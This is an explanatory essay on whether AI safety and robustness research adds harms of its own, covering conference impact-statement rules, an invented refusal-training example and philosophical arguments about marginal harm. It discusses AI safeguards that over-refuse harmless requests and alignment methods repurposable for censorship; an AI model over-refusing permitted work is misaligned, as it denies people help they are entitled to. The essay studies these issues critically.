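# Does AI safety and robustness research add societal harms of its own?

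## What the claim says and the terms it depends on

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some of their output does harm, and safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities drawn up around a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the technical part of this research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

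Papers in this field usually end with an impact statement on the ethical aspects and societal consequences of the work, in a form largely set by the conferences that publish them. Many authors write there that their work adds no risks of its own. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), on getting models to decline questions they cannot answer reliably, states, "We do not foresee significant direct negative societal impacts." *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports no obvious impact "beyond generally making LLMs [large language models] more aligned". *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), on more robust prompts, claims "no direct ethical risks". The fullest wording is in a paper from outside safety research, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), on drawing text from a model, which disclaims "new societal risks beyond those of the underlying base models".

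The no-added-harm claim is that research on the safety or robustness of language models adds no harms beyond those common to deploying them. Many authors in the field do not make this claim. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) warns that someone could misuse its method, which strengthens the parts of a model that produce refusals, to suppress legitimate content. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), on monitoring models for unsafe behaviour, comes closer to making it. The paper reports no "obvious or direct ethical concerns" but says the work could advance AI capabilities as a side effect.

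The word "direct" appears in three of these statements and narrows them a good deal. A harm that depends on someone else's decision, such as a company's choice to release a model, is still a harm but arguably not a direct one.

### Robustness, alignment, safeguards and dual use

Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended on unusual inputs or on inputs designed to mislead it. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) describe it as "withstanding hazards" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. For example, if a customer falsely claims to be the manager and a shop's chatbot still doesn't reveal the staff discount code, the chatbot is robust to that trick.

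Alignment methods are techniques that make a model's behaviour follow a chosen set of intentions, preferences or rules, whoever chooses them. For example, a bank uses an alignment method when it trains its assistant never to recommend particular shares.

A safeguard is anything used to stop a model from giving harmful output. It may be refusal training, which changes the model itself, or a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs. If a homework site's assistant declines to write a pornographic story, its safeguard is working. Safeguards let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. The second error is called over-refusal, as when an assistant won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill".

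Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmith's manual, for example, helps both people who are locked out and burglars. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, gives the standard example in AI, which is that systems that write working code also help to create malware. Some researchers now apply the term to safety work. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) calls alignment methods dual-use technologies, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) acknowledges that an analysis of where defences fail could inform attackers as well as defenders.

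### The harms common to deployment

The claim compares a paper's harms with those "common to deploying" language models, so it needs a list of those common harms. The usual list comes from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which sorts 21 risks into six areas. *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from a later version of that taxonomy, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) used the 2021 version to group the concerns that authors raise in their ethics statements.

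Five years is a long time in this field. The table sets the 2021 areas beside what Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026.

| Area in Weidinger and colleagues | Examples from 2021 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, toxic language, worse performance for some social groups | Bias left out of scope |
| Information hazards | Leaking private data, or inferring it correctly | Privacy left out of scope |
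| Misinformation | False statements, bad medical or legal advice | Fabricated information, flawed code, agents whose failures leave people less time to step in |
| Malicious uses | Disinformation, fraud, malicious code, illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Documented scams, blackmail and intimate imagery; use in real cyberattacks; possible help with biological and chemical weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on systems that seem human, exploitation of users' trust | Signs of weakened critical thinking; companion apps with tens of millions of users |
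| Automation, access and environment | Energy use, worse jobs, unequal access | Possible job losses; environmental costs left out of scope |

The table has no row for loss of control, a risk in the 2026 report in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, because Weidinger and colleagues deliberately set aside risks that depended on capabilities several years off. The right-hand column has gaps because Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that the 2025 edition still covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Those harms persist, so an up-to-date list needs both columns.

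Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms covers the *operation* of language models. It leaves out the working conditions of the people who label training data and most of the environmental harm from training, so anyone who checks a safety paper against it will miss much of the harm that occurs during the research.

Weidinger and colleagues also warned that a measure against one risk can aggravate another. For example, steps against toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups. Worse performance for some groups was already on the list of risks, so whether the measure has added a harm depends on whether "adding" includes increasing an existing harm or only means creating a new kind.

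### Three readings

The answer depends on which of three things the authors mean.

- **No new kind of harm.** Whatever can go wrong with the safer model could already go wrong with the old one.
- **No greater amount of any harm.** Nobody can point to a harm on the list and show that the research has produced more of it.
- **No greater harm on balance.** Some harms may grow, as long as others shrink by at least as much.

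"No greater amount" is the most demanding reading because it entails the other two. A new kind of harm is one whose amount has risen from zero, and a total cannot rise if none of its parts does. The other two readings are independent of each other, since a method could introduce a new kind of harm and still lower the total, or introduce no new kind and raise the total.

"No new kind" is the easiest to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Whether a harm counts as a new kind depends on how broad the categories are. Weidinger and colleagues already list illegitimate censorship under malicious uses, so a safety method that made censorship ten times cheaper would add no new kind of harm.

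Papers' statements about their own harms fit different readings of the claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) says that its proposed safety design for AI agents "introduces no new attack surface", which is mostly a claim about kinds of harm. The same statement allows that using the design prematurely could create false assurance. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) takes the on-balance reading. It names three possible harms of its defensive method, including that better defences may provoke stronger attacks, but holds that the benefits outweigh them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) takes the same position after studying over-refusal, lost performance and extra computation as side effects of defences. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a safety-training paper, lists dual use, over-refusal and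 a false sense of security among its possible negative impacts. Anyone who accepts that over-refusal may rise can no longer claim "no greater amount" of harm, even if they think the benefits outweigh it.

With the shorter statements one cannot tell. "No direct ethical risks" is compatible with all three.

### Added harm, and compared with what

The on-balance reading needs a quantity. Added harm is the expected harm if researchers do and publish the work, minus the expected harm if they do not:

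added harm = E(harm with the research) − E(harm without it)

An expected value is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak that exposes 50,000 people counts as 50 people exposed. *CENTRY* (2026) likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, building on the US standards agency NIST, which combines likelihood with consequences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the main international guide to safety standards also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. If added harm is negative, the research has made the world safer.

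The second term is difficult because nobody can observe the world in which the research did not happen. People who study the release of AI models face the same difficulty when they estimate marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of openly released models as how much they increase harm from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns this into a procedure that first estimates the risk without language models, largely from how often such events have happened in the past, and then estimates what the models add. This procedure does not apply neatly to loss of control, because there is no record from before AI from which to estimate a baseline.

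The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model. According to GovAI, some companies' safety policies now let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if each new model is judged only against existing ones, every step may look small while the total risk grows exponentially.

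For a safety paper, three baselines suggest themselves:

- **No paper.** The model is in use anyway, without the new method.
- **A later paper by others.** Another team publishes much the same method some months afterwards.
- **No deployment.** The developer would have held the model back if the method had not existed.

### An invented example

The following paper and all its numbers are invented. A team trains a model to refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer falls from 10% to 2%, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses, rises from 1% to 4%.

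In the no-paper baseline, the old model already gave some harmful answers and refused some harmless requests, so there is no new kind of harm and the first reading holds. The second reading fails because over-refusal has quadrupled.

The third needs more information. Let *M* be the number of harmful requests per day and *N* the number of harmless ones. Let *a* be the average harm from answering a harmful request and *r* the average harm from refusing a harmless one. Then

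added harm per day = 0.03 × *N* × *r* − 0.08 × *M* × *a*

The research does net good when *a* divided by *r* is greater than 0.375 × *N*/*M*. For a service with a million requests a day (again invented), that gives:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Fewer harmful answers per day | More wrong refusals per day | How many times worse a harmful answer must be to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 29,970 | about 375 |
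| 1 in 100 | 800 | 29,700 | about 37 |
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 15,000 | about 0.4 |

Whether a harmful answer is 37 times as bad as a wrong refusal depends on the requests. If the harmful requests are mostly for rude limericks, it surely isn't. If they are for working malware, one success could outweigh thousands of annoyed users. Wrong refusals vary too. Most waste a minute of someone's time, but a few may turn away a nurse who needs to know at what dose a drug becomes dangerous. The same two percentages can therefore describe a clear improvement on one service and a net harm on another, and a paper that reports only the percentages doesn't show which applies.

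The table also assumes that people ask only once. If attempts are independent, a user has a better-than-even chance of getting at least one harmful answer after 7 tries with the old model and after 35 with the new one. Having to make 35 tries is a real obstacle for a casual user, but it does little to stop someone who uses a script to automate them.

The baseline changes if another team would have published an identical method 180 days later. Using the middle row again, the paper is then responsible only for the effects during those 180 days, which are 144,000 avoided harmful answers and about 5.3 million wrong refusals. The benefits and harms both shrink, so an author who argues that a paper's risks hardly matter because others would soon have published the same thing has to discount its benefits too.

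With no deployment as the baseline, the result can flip. Without the model there would have been no harmful answers from it at all, so the 200 that remain each day count as added, together with every other harm in the list above. Wrong refusals mostly drop out, since a user whom the model turns away is roughly where they would have been without it. Added harm is now positive, although the method removed four fifths of the harmful answers. (The model's benefits might still justify releasing it, but that is a separate sum.)

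Authors who compare their work with "the underlying base models" are in effect using the no-paper baseline. This is reasonable for a model that millions of people already use, but harder to defend when a developer is waiting for a safeguard before releasing a model. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* raises a related worry that defences in its own field may create overconfidence, which could encourage developers to deploy less safe models.

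## What conferences ask and what authors write

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, whose organisers decide whether a paper needs an impact statement and how short the statement may be. A one-line disclaimer at the end of a safety paper may therefore reflect the conference's rules as much as the authors' view of their work.

### How the requirement came about

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed changing peer review in computer science so that authors would discuss both the negative and positive consequences of their work for society in the papers they submit. NeurIPS, one of the most prominent machine learning conferences, made this a rule in 2020. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rule applied to more than 9,000 submissions.

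Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, quote the official instruction to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement didn't count towards the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked, though they could also write almost nothing. For theoretical work, the conference suggested the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" on its FAQ page, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found papers that simply repeated it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) still has a similar sentence.

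The organisers were also unclear about how ethical concerns could affect a paper's acceptance. They said on the questions page that no paper would be rejected solely for its impact statement, but in the call for papers they allowed rejection for ethical considerations.

A year later NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that authors had to fill in. It included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) recounts the new organisers' explanation that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discuss it. Any discussion now took up space in the paper itself. NeurIPS granted an extra page, but authors could fill it with more results.

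In the NeurIPS ethics review, ordinary reviewers flag a paper and ethics specialists then comment on it. Liu and colleagues report that from 2021 the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, although the organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) moved in the opposite direction. It took its 2023 guidelines from the NeurIPS checklist, including the question about negative impacts, and by 2026 it required a written statement.

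### The rules in 2026

ICML and NeurIPS (2026) publish research on every kind of machine learning. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) specialise in language, and most share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own checklist.

| | ICML | NeurIPS | ACL conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must supply | An impact statement | A checklist | A checklist |
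| Separate section in the paper | Required, outside the page limit | Optional, inside the page limit | Optional |
| Shortest acceptable answer | Two ready-made sentences | "No" or "N/A" with a justification | "No" with a justification |
| Grounds for rejection | Ethical grounds, in extreme cases | Ethical grounds, in extreme cases | Systematic failure to answer relevant questions |

Ethics reviewers at ICML and NeurIPS cannot reject papers. Only the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject one over ethical concerns, and they can do so regardless of its scientific quality.

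ICML provides a two-sentence statement that authors may copy word for word if the implications of their work are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". In it, authors state that their paper "presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider first whether something deserves more discussion, and warns that ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper.

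Authors who use this text do not claim that their paper is harmless, since they concede that it has many consequences, which they decline to name. But they may use the text only if the paper's implications are the usual ones for the field, and that condition comes close to the claim of no added harm. Safety researchers who follow the rule have implicitly judged the implications of their own paper to be usual, and they never have to write down their reasons. ICML invites papers on safety and robustness and has no special rule for them.

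ICML's *Research Ethics* sets a more demanding standard. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with a method, its application or its data, and should discuss them thoughtfully. They need not "comprehensively" address risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

This exception matters for safety research because many of its methods are general-purpose. A technique that trains a model to refuse whatever topics its owner lists will work on criticism of a government as well as on bomb recipes. It is hard to call censorship an unforeseeable use, since Weidinger and colleagues listed it among the risks of language models in 2021. Whether it is a speculative use of one particular method is more debatable. The word "comprehensively" is also vague enough that one author could take it to mean that a sentence on censorship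 is enough, and another that the paper can omit the subject.

NeurIPS asks for less text than ICML, but its question is broader. In the current checklist, it asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". It also tells contributors, in its Code of Ethics, to consider how people could use their technology to harm others "through its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". An author who reports only that there are no direct risks has therefore not addressed side effects or misuse. NeurIPS also asks authors who expose a security weakness to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, so its rules cover a risk specific to some safety research.

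The ACL checklist for every submission includes the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Its examples of risks include disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. ACL Rolling Review defines "dual use" unusually broadly, to include harm from misuse, from a system that works as intended, and from a system that people use as intended but that gives wrong results. Under that definition, over-refusal is a dual-use problem even though it involves no misuse.

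None of these organisers wants reviewers to punish honesty. NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and negative impacts. ACL Rolling Review makes a similar promise about limitations and acknowledges that authors may fear reviewers will use complete honesty against them.

Until recently, only reviewers saw a paper's ACL checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that checklists would be published as appendices to papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's large conferences, and continuing at later conferences. The organisers hoped authors would think more carefully if they knew other researchers could read their answers.

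### What researchers found in the statements

Before NeurIPS required a statement, authors hardly ever wrote about harm. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand, and two people independently labelled 40% of the papers as a check.

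"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" examined 100 unusually influential papers and found that 15% gave some justification of how the project met a societal need. Another 17% mentioned a need without explaining the connection, and 68% mentioned none. One paper discussed possible negative effects and one more mentioned them in passing, while 96% presented performance as a merit of the work. The percentages may not hold for the average paper, though the share discussing negative effects could not be much lower than 1%.

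The 2020 rule led most authors to write a statement. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted that year. They treated anything longer than 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. By this measure, authors opted out in 185 papers (10%), for instance by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% among theory papers and 2% among papers on applications.

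The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement and nearly half had spent less than one.

Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, and a difference of one word is weak evidence on its own, but people who read the statements also noticed a lean towards benefits. One possible reason is that researchers have an incentive to focus on risks that don't threaten their employers. About 39% of the papers had at least one author from industry.

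Ashurst and colleagues report that some authors considered only whether their work introduced *new* impacts on society. These authors in effect chose the "no new kind of harm" reading, although NeurIPS had asked about positive and negative consequences in general. Ashurst and colleagues attribute the variety of interpretations partly to the limited official guidance.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random 300 of the same statements and grouped their contents by theme. Robustness and reliability came up in 64 of them (21%), more often than privacy (19%) or the environment (10%). Authors described robustness as a strength of their work or the lack of it as a weakness, and some connected it to safety in uses such as self-driving cars. A robustness researcher could therefore fill a statement with the paper's main result, which already counted as a benefit to society, and nothing in the format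 would make it obvious that harms had been left out.

When the section became optional in 2021, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. The year before, authors had made a real attempt at the section in 90% of papers. Liu and colleagues also read a dozen of the remaining 2021 papers to check for discussions the search had missed, and found none. The two percentages come from different methods, but the gap is much too large to be explained by the difference in method.

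Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of these discussions closely. NeurIPS had asked specifically about *negative* impacts that year.

| What authors wrote or did | Number of statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described positive impacts | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about particular uses or settings | 41 | 18% |
| Mentioned malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce a harm | 26 | 11% |
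| Claimed that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
| Carried out a measure to reduce a harm | 5 | 2% |
| Claimed that benefits outweigh harms | 2 | 1% |

Authors were far more willing to imagine malicious users than to do anything about them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a focus on malicious users can also narrow the discussion, because well-intentioned people cause harm too. This gap is serious for safeguards, because a company that installs an overcautious filter is usually trying to protect its customers.

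In the same study, Liu and colleagues describe the no-added-harm claim under a different name. They say it is common for authors to argue that a paper shares the negative impacts of its whole subfield and adds none of its own, but give no count. In their view, this argument both defends the paper and relieves its authors of responsibility for reducing the harm.

### How ethics reviewers responded

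Liu and colleagues also read all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS made public in 2021, which covered 50 papers. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that remained private, so the public ones are a minority and probably describe the milder cases.

In 14 of the 96 reviews (15%), the reviewer treated the ethical problem as part of a wider one in the field. Some were more lenient for this reason. One reviewer noted that people could misuse a new image generator, but thought the concern was not "particularly unique" to that type of model and saw no reason to reject the paper. Others were less forgiving. In one case, a reviewer complained that a method needed a great deal of data, and the authors replied, in effect, that every other method did too. The reviewer called this an important first step that did not address the core issues.

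A third reviewer accepted that all the ethical issues belonged to a paper's general topic, but concluded that the paper "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem" because it advances the field. Authors who disclaim any new harm start from the same premise and draw the opposite conclusion.

Reviewers paid particular attention to papers on attacks and weaknesses. One recommended removing an example attack from a paper. Another, reviewing an attack on privacy, wrote that ideally the research would also have offered a defence. A third paper presented a method that could help people copy a model. Its authors agreed that "the dangers of designing algorithms for model extraction are very real" and promised to discuss them. These reviewers evidently didn't assume that security research was harmless, though whether such papers help attackers more than defenders is a separate question.

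Most of the reviewers' requests were modest. Reviewers asked authors to add something in about two thirds of the reviews (64) and to take something out in only 6. They asked authors to do more to identify or discuss a problem in 49 reviews and to take steps to reduce it in 26.

### More recent evidence

These studies of NeurIPS and ICML describe papers from 2021 and earlier, before ChatGPT was released. Later evidence comes mostly from language research. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* searched the headings of papers in the ACL's online archive and found ethics statements in about 14% of papers from 2022 (480 of 3,357) and 23% of papers from 2023 (1,100 of 4,691). The statements also became shorter on average.

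*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), the most recent large count, covers all 3,124 published checklists from EMNLP 2025, and its main analysis uses the 1,809 from papers in the main programme. Authors complied less well with the questions on ethics and societal impact than with those on reproducibility, which cover the details others need to repeat an experiment. The guidelines ask authors to reflect on future uses of their work, but the paper found that the form gives them no incentive to do so and that "authors choose to skip it". This suggests that publishing the checklists hasn't been enough to make authors thorough, though their answers might have been worse if the checklists had stayed private.

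*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a smaller field. Few authors wrote statements, and those who did often failed to engage with the ethical implications of their work. The paper especially criticizes the NeurIPS checklist as long, tedious and not visible to most readers, and argues that such forms lead researchers to regard ethics as bureaucracy.

None of these counts is for safety papers alone, so they don't show how many safety papers claim to add no harm, or whether safety researchers write better or worse statements than their colleagues. They do show that statements throughout the field are commonly brief and discuss benefits more than harms. Neither trait is therefore good evidence that a safety researcher is hiding something.

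### Four ways of arguing

Safety researchers make at least four kinds of argument in their papers, and authors in other fields make much the same ones. The quotations below illustrate these arguments, but they are not a sample and can't show how common each one is.

ICML provides a two-sentence impact statement that authors may use in their papers. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a test for AI agents that build their own software tools, went online with an "Impact Statement" section that contains only ICML's instructions to authors, apparently because nobody replaced the template. The section begins "Authors are required to include a statement" and includes the sample text in quotation marks. *Tool-Genesis* is not a safety paper, but safety papers submitted to ICML fall under the same rule and may use the same text. A reader who finds the two sentences in a finished paper cannot tell whether its authors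 weighed the consequences carefully or just pasted in the text.

**Benefits in place of harms.** People whose research is meant to prevent harm naturally write about its benefits instead of its harms. *Steering When Necessary*, for instance, gives more aligned models as its only obvious impact. More alignment is a benefit if the intentions the model follows are good, but the statement doesn't specify whose intentions those are.

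*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), a paper on how neural networks learn, shows the reasoning behind such answers more clearly. It answers "N/A" to the NeurIPS question about impacts. It lists some benefits, such as a more efficient way to diagnose problems in training, but acknowledges that it doesn't discuss negative impacts or misuse. The reason it gives is that the method is "itself a tool for furthering understanding of neural networks". A good purpose makes some harms less likely, but it doesn't prevent other people from misusing the tool. The title of a 2023 paper, *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, states the opposing view.

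Some papers say that any harms belong to the whole field and that their own work adds none. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* makes this claim most fully, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* makes a narrower one about attack surfaces.

The argument is older than current language models and isn't specific to safety research. In 2020 Biggs and colleagues wrote that their method "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning" and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse what was already available (quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues). In October 2026 *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, a theoretical paper, identified no specific impact "beyond the generic effects of progress in learning theory". The wording is much the same from paper to paper, apart from the name of the field.

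Research can increase a known harm without creating a new kind of harm, as when a safety method increases over-refusal. In *Coresets for Clustering with Missing Values* (2021), Vladimir Braverman and colleagues developed a method for sorting data into groups when some of the data is missing. They acknowledged that such sorting can raise problems of fairness and privacy, but expected no "new negative societal impact beyond what is already known", in a passage that Liu and colleagues quote. Even if they were right that no new kind of harm would follow, the method could extend any existing threat to privacy to people whose records are incomplete.

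**Dual use conceded but outweighed.** Some authors name a harmful use of their work and argue that the good it does is greater. The harmful use is often easy to concede in robustness research, because finding a flaw is the first step towards repairing it. According to a 2021 NeurIPS paper on verification, which means proving mathematically how a neural network will behave, the flaws it exposes can help to make networks more robust but also "can be exploited by an adversary". *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* concedes a harmful use too, but judges that the benefits are greater.

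The argument that benefits outweigh harms is the most informative of the four, because it gives readers specific harms to check. It also needs the most evidence, because it depends on the total benefits and the total harms. In one statement that Liu and colleagues quote, the authors asked for extra caution about malicious applications, then said they believed advances in AI "will do more good than harm". Liu and colleagues object that authors who make this argument don't weigh the two sides thoroughly.

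## The case that safety work adds no harm

Most impact statements are too short to argue much for the claim that safety work adds no harm, so a fair test of it needs a better defence than they usually offer. This section draws five arguments from papers, conference rules and moral philosophy. Some support a weaker version of the claim, or support it for a single paper, but none shows that safety research as a whole does not increase any harm.

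### The harms come from the model

Companies will deploy language models whether or not a particular safety paper is published. The harms that worry people, such as fraud and false information, come from those models. If both claims are true, the paper adds none of these harms.

*ControlJEPA* (2026), a paper on making language models more reliable, lists three risks in a checklist answer: "misuse, misinformation, and unsafe deployment of capable generative systems". All three would exist without the paper, so the answer fits the argument that safety work adds no harm.

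The argument has a respectable basis in ethics. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. If you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that somebody else will save the life if you don't, Parfit thinks you should save the arm. By the same reasoning, harm that a model would cause anyway doesn't count against a paper about that model.

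But this argument covers only the harms that the paper leaves unchanged. A new refusal method changes the model and so causes some of its later behavior. In the invented example above, the method quadrupled over-refusal without creating a new kind of harm. The argument therefore supports the claim that safety work adds no new kind of harm, but not that it adds no more of an existing kind. It also can't show whether total harm rises or falls, because it doesn't include any amounts.

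The premise about deployment is also false if the developer is withholding the model until it has a safeguard, as in the no-deployment baseline above.

### Others would soon publish the same thing

Several teams often work on the same problem with the same tools. If one team withheld its method, another would probably publish something similar within months. A single paper therefore makes its effects happen only slightly sooner and adds almost no harm.

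Glover (1975) opens a well-known essay with a weapons scientist who reasons in this way. Glover observed that most people aren't inclined to take the excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary, he accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but argued that acts often make more difference than they seem to.

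The argument can be sound for a single paper. If an identical paper would have appeared later anyway, the first one adds only the harm that occurs during its head start, as in the 180-day example above, and may come close to satisfying all three readings. In practice the later paper would rarely be identical, because a rival team might have made different decisions about whether to measure over-refusal and whether to release its code.

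The claim that safety work adds no harm, however, is about safety and robustness research in general. Suppose teams in Zurich and Seoul independently finish the same method. Each team can truthfully say that the other would have published it, so neither paper made a difference on its own. But the method is available to others only because somebody published it.

Parfit discussed a case with the same structure. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made him worse off, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. So if only the effects of single acts matter, neither did anything wrong. Parfit found this absurd and concluded that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

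Parfit later withdrew part of this. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) argued that moral judgements of individuals never need to appeal to combined effects, because it is enough to ask what each person had reason to expect from their own act. He changed his account of each gunman's guilt but still held that the two *together* had acted wrongly, so the revision does not help to clear a whole field of wrongdoing.

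#### Small chances of a large effect

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes the general problem that people could avoid or reduce a serious harm if enough of them made a certain choice, but no single person's choice seems to make a difference.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, answers that in many such cases one act triggers the harm and nobody knows in advance which one. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but every 25th leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. The expected effect is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly.

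Suppose 200 papers each make content filters a little cheaper, until a large messaging service decides they are cheap enough to install. Its filter blocks a million harmless messages a year. If each paper is equally likely to be the one that tips the decision, an author who says "my paper changed nothing" will be right 199 times out of 200, but each paper's expected harm is still 5,000 blocked messages a year.

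*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) uses the term "rounding to zero" for the mistake of treating a tiny chance as no chance. Parfit's example was nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many components in many reactors, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon.

Budolfson (2018) argues against this solution in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Nefsky (2016) objects in *Featured Philosop-her* that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice. For example, if the messaging service would have installed the filter after any 150 of the 200 papers, taking away one paper would have changed nothing. Parfit has a similar case in which people pour water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Once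 the cart is full, another pint spills out and helps nobody.

This dispute matters much more to an individual author than to the claim about the field. If Kagan is right, each of the 200 papers has a small expected harm, and together these harms add up to a million blocked messages. If Budolfson and Nefsky are right, many of the papers may add no harm, but the service still blocks a million messages. Either way, the argument fails for the field on the "no greater amount" reading. It gives no support on the other two readings either, because no other field would publish the same work if this one didn't.

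Assigning every paper an equal share of the field's harm is open to Parfit's objection that equal shares can lead people to make bad choices. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four volunteers are already on their way. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. Under equal shares, the fifth volunteer would be credited with saving 20 lives by joining and ten by going elsewhere. A volunteer who joined for that reason would leave the ten to die without saving any more miners.

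#### Tiny effects on many people

Sometimes the harm is certain but very small for each person. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, when each villager has a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but each bandit has taken the equivalent of a whole lunch, and Glover thought this was the right measure of the harm each had done.

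Safeguards can spread their harms just as thinly. A filter that delays ten million people by three seconds each takes up about 347 days of human time in total, although no one person has grounds for complaint. Shrader-Frechette (1987) called Parfit's main arguments about imperceptible harms "highly questionable" but agreed with his conclusion that people ought not to ignore such effects when they fall on large numbers. An author who reports no harm because each user barely notices it makes the mistake of ignoring these effects.

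### Nobody can foresee every use

People are responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. A general method has more possible uses than anyone could list, so researchers aren't responsible for every remote misuse of their work.

Conferences partly agree. ICML does not require authors to cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method. NeurIPS gives an example in its checklist guidance, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reproduces. Under that guidance, it is legitimate to point out that people could use improved generative models to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), but a paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that someone could use it to train a deepfake model faster.

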